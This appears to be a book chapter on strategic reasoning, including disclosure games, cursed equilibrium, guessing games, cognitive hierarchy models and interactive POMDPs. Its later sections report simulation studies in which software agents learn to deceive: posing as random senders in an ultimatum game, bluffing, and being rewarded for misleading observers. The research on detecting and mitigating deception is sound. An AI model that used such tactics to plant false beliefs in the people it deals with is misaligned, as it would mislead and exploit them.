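Twenty-one laboratories repeated the experiment in 2017 under a plan agreed in advance. When they counted everyone assigned to each condition, the hurried group contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the other group, whereas the same calculation on the original data gives 8.6 points more. About two-thirds of the hurried participants had missed the deadline. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.4 points more, but this comparison is misleading because people who manage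 to decide within ten seconds may already differ from slower people in how generous they are.

The replication is good evidence that this kind of time pressure doesn't make people more cooperative. Some later tests used other methods, but a 2020 meta-analysis by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found an overall effect only because it included six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. Many people cooperate with strangers and trust them with money, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so because generosity comes to mind first.

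### Why silence should count as bad news

When a seller could prove that his car is good but doesn't, a buyer should ask why. The economist Paul Milgrom worked out the consequences of this reasoning in 1981, and Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin later turned it into a simple game. A sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. He can reveal it or say nothing, but he can't lie. A receiver then guesses the number. She earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

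If the receiver reads nothing into silence, she will guess the average, 3. A sender with a 4 or a 5 will then reveal it to get a higher guess. The silent senders must therefore have a 1, a 2 or a 3, which average 2. Once the receiver realises this and guesses 2, a sender with a 3 will reveal it too. Silence now means 1 or 2, so she should guess 1.5, and a sender with a 2 also does better by revealing it. Only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain from revealing his number. A fully rational receiver should therefore treat silence as a 1, and the sender then gets no advantage from knowing more than she does. Economists call this process unravelling.

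In the experiment Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, unravelling stopped partway. Senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so they guessed too high on average. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately, and those who expected high guesses withheld more. Receivers improved when they got repeated feedback about the numbers they had misjudged, of a kind that car buyers seldom get.

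How suspicious a buyer should be of a seller's silence depends on whether the seller has anything to reveal. Suppose, as before, that 10% of hatchbacks have the slipping gearbox, and that a sound car is worth $9,000 to the buyer and a faulty one $7,000. Some sellers have an inspection report, which they show if it is good and withhold if it is bad. The table shows what the buyer should conclude when she sees no report.

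| Share of sellers who have a report | Chance of a fault, given silence | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $8,800 |
| Half | 18% | $8,636 |
| 90% | 53% | $7,947 |
| All | 100% | $7,000 |

A buyer should worry more when a dealer with his own workshop says nothing about a car's condition than when a retired man does, because the retired man may never have had the car inspected. If the dealer says he hasn't got round to an inspection and she believes him because of the truth default (the tendency to believe what people say), she will stop being suspicious of his silence.

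### Misleading people without a lie

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes lying (departing from what the language prescribes) from deceiving (leaving someone with a false belief). A bias does not harm a rational listener who can predict it. If every seller calls a fair car "good" and a good one "excellent", buyers who allow for this are not deceived. A seller who truthfully calls his good car "good" then misleads them, because they take it to be only fair.

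In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues tested whether ordinary people allow for such tactics. They recruited 401 sellers and 401 buyers online and paired them. Each seller offered five lotteries that paid nothing, 10 coins or, always with a 1% chance, a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins. Across all the possible lotteries, the average ticket was worth 4.3 coins.

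Depending on their group, sellers could hide the odds of the jackpot, show a flattering sample of past results, or do both. To hide the odds, a seller gave only the combined chance of the two prizes, so a buyer might read "30%: either 10 coins or 120 coins". The flattering sample was the five best results from 400 draws, and buyers knew how the experimenters had picked them. Sellers with one of these options used it nearly 80% of the time, and sellers with both used at least one 91% of the time. The table shows how buyers responded.

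| What the buyer saw | Average belief about the chance of the jackpot | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds | 4.9% | 12.7 coins |
| Full odds and the best draws | 9.4% | 16.3 coins |
| Combined odds | 18.6% | 20.0 coins |
| Combined odds and the best draws | 21.2% | 23.1 coins |

Even when buyers saw the full odds, they put the chance of the jackpot at nearly five times the stated 1%. They overestimated it by much more when they saw only the combined chance of winning a prize. That combined chance averaged about 30%, so splitting it equally between the two prizes would have given the jackpot only 15%. A suspicious buyer would have guessed lower, since a seller with a likely jackpot would want to say so. Once Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues accounted for buyers' beliefs, the format no longer had a significant effect on what buyers would pay. This suggests that buyers overpaid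 because they misjudged the odds rather than because they enjoyed the mystery.

The buyers' mistake was partly excusable. The instructions told sellers that buyers would not know about the other formats, so a buyer who saw combined odds didn't know that her seller had chosen to hide anything. Some buyers, though, saw several formats over the five rounds and could have worked it out. The experiment shows how strongly hidden odds affect beliefs, but it is a weaker test of whether people draw the right conclusion when they notice that someone has left something out.

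Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues describe the result as sophisticated sellers facing naive buyers, even though both came from the same pool of people. The sellers correctly expected hidden odds and flattering samples to raise buyers' hopes, but they were less precise about how much, and they overestimated how hopeful buyers would be when they saw the full odds. In the disclosure game, too, silence still partly misled players who switched between the two roles. People who can hide bad news evidently don't always suspect others of hiding it. The seller has the easier problem because he only has to see which presentation looks better, while the buyer has to imagine the presentations the seller rejected.

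### What a seller's "yes" reveals

A seller can also reveal what he knows by accepting an offer. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman showed in 1985 how easily buyers miss this. In their problem, a company is worth v to its owner, where v is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The buyer would run it better, so it is worth 1.5v to her. Only the owner knows v. The buyer makes one bid, b, and he accepts if it is at least v.

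This looks like a good opportunity, because the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. But he accepts a bid of 60 only if v is 60 or less. The companies she can get for 60 are therefore worth an average of 30 to him and 45 to her, so she loses 15 on average whenever he says yes. For any bid b up to 100, the owner accepts with probability b/100, and an accepted company is worth an average of 0.75b to her. Her average profit is

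(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −0.0025b².

This is negative for every bid above zero, so she should bid nothing.

A buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals takes the company to be worth 50 to its owner on average, and so 75 to her, whether or not he accepts. She expects a bid of b to earn her (b/100) × (75 − b), which is highest at b = 37.5. At that bid she expects a profit of about 14, but she actually loses about 3.5 on average.

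Participants in experiments typically bid even more, often between 50 and 75, and lose between 6 and 14 on average. Few learn to stop, even after many rounds with feedback. One reason may be that the feedback is noisy, because a third of accepted bids make a profit. A buyer who bids 60 and gets a company worth 55 to the owner earns 22.5, and may conclude that her strategy works.

Reasoning correctly saves the buyer from a loss but doesn't get her the company. If she knew v, she and the owner could agree on a price between v and 1.5v and share an average gain of 25. When only the owner knows v, a rational buyer bids nothing and that gain is lost, even though neither has lied or made a mistake.

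### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin built a general theory of this error in 2005. They called it cursed equilibrium after the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The buyer, for example, knows that the owner accepts a bid of 40 in 40% of cases but doesn't fully appreciate that those are the cases in which the company is worth least.

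A number χ, from 0 to 1, measures the size of the error. At 0 the buyer makes full use of what acceptance reveals, and at 1 she ignores it completely. In between, she values an accepted company at a mixture of the naive estimate and the correct one:

χ × 75 + (1 − χ) × 0.75b.

The bid that then looks best to her is 150χ/(1 + 3χ). When χ is 1, this gives the naive bid of 37.5. When χ is 0.5, she bids 30 and loses 2.25 on average. Even when χ is 0.2, she bids 18.75 and loses about 0.9.

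χ can also describe a receiver who is not suspicious enough of silence. In the secret-number game, a receiver with a χ of 1 guesses 3 when the sender says nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then keep quiet, and her guess is too high by 1.5 on average. The sender with a 2 gains by keeping quiet only if χ is above one-third. Below that, receivers are suspicious enough that he reveals his number, and unravelling is complete even though they still make a small error.

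Cursed equilibrium can't explain every bid people make in the company problem, because it never predicts one above 37.5. People who bid between 50 and 75 may assume that the average owner wants at least 50 and that the company is worth 75 to them as buyers, and then pick a number in between.

The error may also have less to do with other minds than the story of a buyer and an owner suggests. Gary Charness and Dan Levin reported in 2009 that people still overbid when the experimenters replaced the owner with a mechanical rule. Participants had no intentions to misread, but they still had to consider what would be true if their bid succeeded. If that step is the difficult one, understanding the dealer better may not protect the car buyer. Suppose she values the hatchback at $8,800, given the 10% risk of a bad gearbox, and offers $8,000. A dealer who would never sell a sound one for less than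 $8,500 accepts only if the gearbox is bad. She expects to gain $800, but if he accepts, she loses $1,000, because a car with a bad gearbox is worth only $7,000 to her.

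## How many steps of "she thinks that I think" people take

A car buyer who realises that a dealer will accept $8,000 only for a bad car has thought one step further than a buyer who looks only at the price. The dealer may have thought a step beyond that, about what she will conclude if he accepts too quickly. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, and economists use a simple guessing game to find out how many steps people take.

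Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is nearest to two-thirds of the average. If the average is 60, the target is 40. Economists call this game the beauty contest because in 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest. To win, a reader has to ignore her own taste and predict what the others will predict.

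### From 50 down to 0

In level-k reasoning, where each level best-responds to the one below, every level has its own number in this game. Level-0 players don't reason about others, and if they choose at random, their numbers average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and chooses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to choose 33.3, so she chooses 22.2, and a level-3 player chooses 14.8. In general, a level-k player chooses

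50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

A careful player would go slightly lower, because her own number counts towards the average. Against seven random numbers, for example, the best choice is 31.8.

These numbers shrink towards 0, the game's only equilibrium. If everyone in a class chose 10, the target would be 6.7, and any one student could win outright by switching to 7. Someone can always gain by going lower unless everyone chooses 0.

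A player can also reach 0 by starting from 100 and ruling numbers out. The average can't be more than 100, so the target can't be more than 66.7, and there is no point in choosing a higher number. If all the players see this, the limit falls to 44.4, and if they all know that they all see it, the limit falls to 29.6. After eleven rounds the limit is about 1.2. Each round requires a further assumption about the other players, first that they are rational, then that they know the others are rational, then that they know the others know it, and so on.

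### What people choose the first time

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reported how 67 German students played in groups of 15 to 18, seated far apart in a classroom. The winner of each round got 20 marks, about $13. First-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose below 10. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the level-1 and level-2 choices, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Another tenth were above 67, which is never a sensible guess.

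People might choose 33 for reasons unrelated to levels, so Nagel also changed the multiplier. When the target was half the average, guesses averaged 27 and clustered near 25 and 12.5, as the level-k formula predicts. When it was four-thirds of the average, the mean guess rose to 60, so the students were evidently responding to the multiplier.

The four-thirds version also shows where players' reasoning began. Someone who starts from 100 and multiplies by four-thirds stays at the top of the scale, while someone who starts from 50 moves to 67 and then 89. Only 10% of players chose 99, 100 or 1, so most people seem to begin by imagining a typical guess and responding to it, rather than by ruling out impossible numbers.

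### Why the deepest reasoner loses

If the average is 35, the target is about 23. A player who has reasoned all the way to 0 is then further from the target than anyone who chose a number between 1 and 46. She understood the game but wrongly assumed that everyone else did too. In Nagel's first round, the best guess was about 25, close to the level-2 choice, and about a quarter of the players chose a number near it.

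To win, a player has to reason one step further than the others, and reasoning five steps further is as bad as being behind. In this game, a player who could take any number of steps and knew how many the others would take would choose 23. In other games, a player who reasons further can use such knowledge to exploit one who takes fewer steps.

The right number of steps also changes as people learn. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and after each one she wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard. The groups' median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. After the first round, players had a new starting point, the average they had just seen. Measured from there, the most common choice was still two steps down in every round, so the lower guesses don't necessarily show deeper reasoning. The share of players who went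 three steps down rose from 12% in the second round to 25% in the fourth, but by then the steps were so close together that a difference of two or three points could change a player's level.

Nagel preferred a simpler explanation, in which players correct their last mistake. If they guessed too high relative to the previous round's average, they guess lower relative to the latest average next time, and if they guessed too low, they do the reverse. About 73% of the adjustments by players who hadn't won fitted this rule. So a group can get close to 0 even if nobody has worked out why 0 is the equilibrium.

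### A population of mixed levels

In level-k reasoning, a player's beliefs about the other players become less accurate as she takes more steps. A level-10 player expects everyone else to be at level 9, so she chooses 0.9 and loses badly. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) corrected this by letting each player expect a mixture of all the levels below her own.

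In their model, the levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution, so the share of people at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. The share at each level is τ/k times the share at the level below, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and his co-workers chose this shape because each extra step puts more strain on working memory. They also assumed that people are overconfident. Each player knows the relative shares of the levels below hers but doesn't realise that anyone thinks as far ahead as she does.

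If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player therefore takes the others to be 40% level 0 and 60% level 1. She expects an average of

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40

and chooses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The table compares the choices in the two models.

| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k choice | Cognitive hierarchy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
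| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, choices settle at about 22.3, which is two-thirds of the average guess in such a population. Deeper reasoning does no harm here, because a deep reasoner's beliefs about the others become nearly correct, but it brings almost no benefit after the third or fourth step.

Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guessing-game results. The estimates averaged 1.6 but varied widely from group to group.

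| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Company chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
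| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The most common guess among the game theorists was 0, but their average guess was 19.1, which put the target at about 13. Even in this group, a player who guessed 13 would have beaten one who guessed 0.

The same few steps can bring a group close to equilibrium in a different game. Suppose many firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market that has room for 30% of them. Firms that enter earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, while firms that stay out earn 0.5. With τ at 1.5, the level-0 firms toss a coin, so 11% of all firms enter that way. Level-1 firms expect half the others to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 firms, a quarter of the population, expect only 20% to enter, so they go in. Higher-level firms expect the market to be too full and stay out. In total about 36% enter, close to the 30% the market has room for.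 Real players come similarly close without communicating, and Daniel Kahneman wrote of such results that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Deeper reasoners offset the shallower ones' mistakes in this game because it pays to do the opposite of the crowd, whereas in the guessing game they follow the shallower players' guesses down.

### When nobody needs to guess what others think

The model fails badly in the two-player guessing game, where the lower number always wins. If one player chooses 0 and the other 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, which is closer to 0. A player who chooses 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other does, so she doesn't need to predict his choice. (With three players the lowest number can lose, since 30 beats both 0 and 60.) According to the model, everyone who takes at least one step, or 78% of players when τ is 1.5, should choose 0.

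*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which only 10% of 132 students and 36% of 130 professionals who knew game theory chose 0. The students' average choice was 35.6, about the same as in large groups.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) checked whether arithmetic was the obstacle. They showed 72 students the other players' numbers in a nine-player contest and let them use a calculator, and 59 found the best reply. Only 16 of the 72 chose 0 in at least one of two two-player contests. Most could calculate a reply to known numbers but didn't notice that 0 was safe whatever the other player chose. Some apparent failures to read other minds are therefore failures to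 think through the rules of the game, as with the buyers who overbid against a mechanical owner.

### Ability, or belief about the others

A guess of 33 has at least two explanations. The player may be unable to think any further, or she may expect the others to choose at random, in which case 33 is the right answer. The differences between chief executives and game theorists are ambiguous in the same way, because game theorists in these contests were usually playing against other game theorists.

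*Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) separated the two by changing only the opponents. Undergraduates in New York played in groups of eight for a prize of $10. In one class, the students played each other. In another, they played seven economics graduate students who had already chosen their numbers, and were told in the instructions that these opponents had training in such games. In a third, they played seven computers that picked numbers at random, and were told this in the instructions.

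| Opponents | Undergraduates | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 |

Undergraduates guessed lower when their opponents were graduate students. About 10% chose a number below 1, whereas none did against fellow undergraduates. Some of them must have been able to reason further than they normally bother to.

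The average guess was almost the same against undergraduates and against computers, but 49% of players facing computers chose a number from 30 to 37, compared with 25% of those facing other undergraduates. The computers chose numbers at random, so anyone who can take at least one step should choose about 32 against them. The computer version therefore measures the ability to take a step without any need to guess at beliefs, and by this measure only about half the students had it. That figure is rough because someone who reasoned correctly but multiplied badly counts as a failure.

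In another experiment, 54 students in Vancouver named a number for each of eight possible mixes of seven computers and graduate students, from all computers to all graduate students. The average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers. Because the same people made all eight choices, differences between classes can't explain the trend. In a similar comparison, the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against language models.

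Standard level-k theory assumes that each player expects everyone else to be at a lower level, so it does not allow for an opponent who thinks further than the player does. Agranov and colleagues therefore assumed that undergraduates take graduate students to be one level above themselves. Under that assumption, an undergraduate who normally chooses 22 expects the graduate students to choose about 14 and goes down to about 9.5, while one who normally chooses 33 goes down to about 14. The average guess actually fell by much less, only 6.5 points, and a fifth of the undergraduates still guessed between 30 and 37. Many of the undergraduates may have felt that graduate students would choose "something lower" and reduced their own number without counting steps.

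People don't always act on their beliefs. In a study of two-person games by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker, cited by Agranov and colleagues, players chose a move and also stated what they expected their partner to do. As many as 40% of the choices were not the best reply to the stated belief. An experimenter who infers a player's level of reasoning from the number they chose is assuming that the choice follows from the player's beliefs, which is often not the case.

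Practice at thinking ahead in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Agranov and colleagues mention a guessing game that Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank ran with chess players, who performed very similarly to the general population.

### Stopping when the next step isn't worth it

If people can take more steps when they have a reason to, something other than ability must often determine where they stop. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, propose that people act as if they weigh the effort of another step of reasoning against its benefit. The effort depends on how good the person is at this kind of reasoning, and the benefit depends on the stakes of the game. How far a person reasons is therefore separate from how far they think their opponent can reason.

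Suppose a first step of reasoning raises a player's chance of winning from 5% to 15%, a second step raises it to 20%, and she finds a step worth the effort only if it adds more than 60 cents to her expected winnings. With a $10 prize, the first step adds $1 and the second only 50 cents, so she stops at one. With a $100 prize, the second step adds $5, so she takes it.

Her choice then depends on the lower of two limits. If she has worked out four steps but thinks her opponents will take only one, she will act as a level-2 player. If she has worked out only one, she will stay near 33 however clever her opponents are. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing the prize and the opponents separately. A larger prize should affect how far people reason, while a cleverer opponent should affect only those who had worked out more steps than they used.

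The evidence on prizes is suggestive but thin. In guessing games with an equilibrium of 72, Camerer and colleagues estimated that τ was roughly twice as high when the stakes were $4 per person per round as when they were $1, but only 14 people played for the higher amount. Their high estimates for Caltech students and game theorists also fit the theory, since reasoning takes such people less effort.

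As with resource-rational analysis, experimenters can test this theory only if they measure or fix the cost of thinking beforehand.

### Following many minds in a story

A level-2 guess requires only one belief about a belief, because the player thinks that the others think the average will be 50. People can follow far longer chains when someone else lays them out. In 1998, Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall gave students short stories and asked what one character thought that another believed or wanted. The students did well with up to about four layers and made many more mistakes at five. In 2015, Cathleen O'Grady and her co-workers reported that adults could follow at least seven, and that watching actors play the scene may make this easier than getting a description of it.

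The two results differ on the limit, but in both it is well above the number of layers people use in the guessing game. In the story tasks, people are told every layer and can tell from the question how many matter. In the guessing game, a player has to think of the next layer herself and then decide whether the other players have thought of it too.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) make this distinction central in *Mind Your Theory*. They divide mentalizing into deciding whether to do it, and how deeply, and then inferring what the other person thinks, given that depth. They call the number of layers the depth of mentalizing. The paper mainly criticizes tests for language models, which usually make the required depth obvious and so test only the inference. The same criticism applies to story tests with people. A high score shows that someone can follow four layers, but not whether she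 will think of even the second when a dealer makes her an offer.

### When more depth means more suspicion

Wagner and colleagues infer from earlier research that the depth of mentalizing people need depends on whether their interests conflict. People who are cooperating can manage with very shallow mentalizing because they can rely on shared norms and goals. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs don't need to consider what each believes about the other's beliefs. In competition, deeper mentalizing helps people avoid being deceived, but it takes more time and energy and is hard to keep up for long.

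A person who reasons through only a few steps with a competitor may therefore miss his bad intentions, while one who reasons through many steps with someone who is cooperating may come to believe that he means to harm her. Alon and his co-workers connected this second error with paranoia in earlier work.

Suppose 10% of private sellers are hiding a serious fault in their car. 60% of the honest sellers volunteer that the tyres are worn, as do 30% of those hiding a fault. When a seller volunteers this, the chance that he is hiding a fault falls from 10% to about 5%. But a buyer may suspect that he mentioned the tyres only to make her trust him about the gearbox. If she assumes that 90% of dishonest sellers would mention worn tyres and only 30% of honest ones would, she will put the chance of a hidden fault at 25%. She has reasoned one step further than a buyer who takes the remark as a good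 sign, but her estimate is much less accurate. If she turns down a sound car because of it, she will probably never learn that she was wrong.

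## How a deeper reasoner exploits a shallower one

The buyer reasoned too deeply about an honest seller and suspected him. If the seller instead reasons more deeply than the buyer, he can predict what she will conclude from each thing he does and act accordingly. In the guessing game this advantage was small, because players needed to be only one step ahead of the others. It can grow when two parties deal with each other repeatedly, because the deeper reasoner can use early moves to shape what the other believes later.

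### Planning when someone else is planning too

Models of such dealings often build on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a simpler model of one agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates it with a game in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a prize. The agent gains 10 points for finding the prize and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also give up 1 point to listen, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

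After one growl, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door would still lose 6.5 points on average, since 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second growl from the same side, the probability rises to 97%, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points. The agent should therefore wait for the second growl.

Suppose a second agent is also playing, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. If the second agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl no longer helps locate the tiger. An ordinary POMDP can treat the second agent only as noise, for example as a fixed 10% chance each turn that a given door opens. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP replaces the noise with a model of the second agent. The first agent can then work out that the second will probably open a door after hearing two matching growls, and stop relying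 on old growls at about that time.

The agent's beliefs now cover two things: the state of the world, s, and the other agent's type, θ, which consists of that agent's preferences and its own beliefs. After the other agent acts, the first agent updates both:

bₖ(s, θₖ₋₁ | action) ∝ P(action | s, θₖ₋₁) × bₖ(s, θₖ₋₁).

This is the rule the observer used on the woman who walked past a café, except for the subscripts, which mean that an agent of depth k reasons about agents of depth k − 1. The agent must also track how the other's beliefs change during the game.

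Without a limit on depth, each agent's beliefs would contain the other's beliefs about it, and so on for ever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid this by starting with a lowest level, where agents have beliefs only about the world. Agents at the next level also have beliefs about those agents, and so on. As with the observer's lists of possible beliefs, each added level multiplies the computation.

### Posing as a random sender

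In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) used this framework to simulate a deeper agent exploiting a shallower one. Their agents consider only the level immediately below their own, unlike Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's, which consider every lower level. They also number depths from −1, which describes an agent that models nobody. A depth-0 agent models others as depth −1, so it corresponds roughly to level 1 in level-k reasoning, and a depth-1 agent to level 2. The match is rough because a depth −1 agent may still pursue its own payoff, whereas level-0 players in the guessing game choose at random.

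The simulated agents played an ultimatum game for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender received 1 unit of money and offered the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepted, they split the money that way. If it refused, both got nothing.

The receiver had depth 0, so it considered only three senders, none of which models anybody. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often, whatever the receiver does. The other two are threshold senders. One aims to keep at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. A threshold sender opens with an offer near zero, raises it after a refusal, and repeats an offer once the receiver has accepted it.

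Refusing a low offer makes sense against a threshold sender. If turning down 0.1 in the first round raises the next eleven offers from 0.1 to 0.4, the receiver loses 0.1 and gains 3.3. Against a random sender, refusing achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer. In the simulations, the receiver quickly identified which kind of depth −1 sender it faced and did well against it.

Alon and colleagues then matched the receiver with a depth-1 sender that could simulate all this reasoning. This sender opened with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never do, so the receiver concluded that it was facing a random sender. The sender then cut its offers sharply, but the receiver still believed they were random. On average, a sender with the low threshold kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with the high threshold kept 70% more.

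### Why correct updating keeps the receiver fooled

The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose that it initially considers the sender equally likely to be random or to have a threshold, and that a threshold sender opens with an offer of 0.5 in one game out of 200. A random sender does so in one game out of 11, so after seeing that offer, the receiver should be 95% sure that the sender is random.

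The receiver accepts the 0.5, and the next offer is 0.1. The receiver treats the cut as further evidence that the sender is random, because a threshold sender would have repeated the 0.5. A person might instead see it as a sign of bad faith. If threshold senders always repeat an accepted offer, the probability that this sender is one of them falls to zero and stays there whatever happens next, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

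Suppose the sender offers 0.1 in each of the last eleven rounds. The chance that a random sender would do this is about 1 in 285 billion. But a random sender is equally unlikely to produce any other particular series of eleven offers, so the receiver sees nothing odd about this one. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to compare the explanations on its list, and the true one isn't on it. If the receiver accepts every offer, it ends up with 1.6 units instead of the 6 it expected, and the sender keeps 10.4, or 73% more than the receiver expected.

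The false belief hurts the receiver by persuading it that refusing is pointless, when refusing was its only way to get better offers. A car dealer can get the same result by saying that head office sets his prices. If the buyer believes him, she sees no reason to haggle, although he might have taken $500 off if she had started to leave.

No people took part in these simulations, and the result depends on the three-item list that Alon and colleagues gave the receiver. A receiver that also considered senders who pretend to be random might have detected the deception, but in this framework it would then have depth 2. The simulations show how a gap in depth can lead to exploitation, but not how often people are exploited this way.

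### Bluffing against a player who expects it

Greater depth can also hurt the agent that has it. Alon and colleagues simulated a 12-round zero-sum game in which one player chooses a row of a payoff table and the other chooses a column. The table shows how much the row player wins from the column player. It is drawn at random from two possible tables and stays the same throughout the game. Only the row player knows which table is in use. The column player sees no payoffs until the end, so it can learn only from the row player's moves.

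| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A depth −1 row player treats the three columns as equally likely. In game 1 it plays Top, which averages 2 compared with 0.67 for Bottom, and in game 2 it plays Bottom for the same reason. A depth-0 column player can therefore tell which game is being played from the row player's move. When it sees Top, it infers game 1, chooses Middle and loses nothing.

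A depth-1 row player exploits this by opening with Bottom in game 1. The column player then infers that they are playing game 2, chooses Left, and loses 4 points. In the simulations, the row player finished an average of 7 points ahead.

Against a depth-2 column player, the same bluff fails. This player expects the bluff, so it takes Bottom as a sign of game 1 and chooses Right, and the row player loses 2. The row player can't represent an opponent that has seen through its bluff, so it attributes the strange choice to chance and keeps bluffing. The extra layer of reasoning that helped it against a shallower opponent hurts it here. If it had played Top throughout, it could not have lost anything, since no payoff in the top row of game 1 is below zero.

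### How a good rule becomes a lever

The receiver's rule, like the food critic's rule about cafés, works until someone chooses his actions to exploit it. Then, the more reliably the receiver follows the rule, the more precisely the sender can steer what the receiver does. A dealer exploits the same kind of rule when he mentions worn tyres so that a buyer will trust him about the gearbox.

To manipulate someone this way, the deeper reasoner usually has to give something up first. The sender in the example above gave away half the money in the first round, and the dealer may have to take something off the price for the tyres. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain, or enough money is still at stake, to earn it back. In earlier work that Alon and colleagues mention, buyers who reasoned more deeply pretended to want an item they didn't care about. A seller watching them misjudged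 their tastes and offered the item they really wanted at a lower price.

The victim need not follow Bayes' rule exactly for this to work. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained software agents to play a game in which one team tries to rescue a general and another tries to kill him. The soldiers don't know who belongs to which team. Some agents on the killers' team received a bonus for each move that would mislead an observer about their team:

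bonus = −log ρ,

where ρ is the factor by which the move would multiply the observer's belief in the agent's true role, if the observer used Bayes' rule. A move that halves this belief earns a bonus of about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and one that doubles it costs the same amount. The bonus is small when the observer already knows the agent's role.

Aitchison and colleagues report that the bonus produced agents that deceived others and played better, even though the other agents in the game didn't explicitly use Bayes' rule. An approximate model of the victim's reasoning can evidently be enough, so a dealer wouldn't need to understand his customers perfectly to influence what they believe.

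The stronger party can use the same ability to help. Alon and colleagues note that when two agents want the same result, the deeper reasoner usually gains by revealing what the other doesn't know. A mechanic who realises that his friend won't understand "the gearbox flares" can drive until the oil is hot and let her feel the gearbox slip. Like the deceptive sender, he chooses his actions for their effect on her beliefs, but he leaves her with a true belief.

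### What another layer is worth

If one extra layer of reasoning gives such an advantage, we might expect people to have evolved to use as many layers as they can. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested how much each layer adds by having simulated agents play four zero-sum games against each other. They call the layers orders, and a zero-order agent attributes no beliefs or goals to anyone, though it can learn from its opponent's past actions. Their first order corresponds roughly to depth 0 in Alon and colleagues' numbering, and their second order to depth 1.

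Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest of the four games. Suppose Anna has been playing rock a lot. A zero-order opponent, Ben, notices the pattern and plays paper. If Anna expects this, she plays scissors. If Ben expects that, he plays rock, and if Anna goes one step further, she plays paper. That is the move Ben started with three steps earlier, so reasoning more deeply leads to no new moves.

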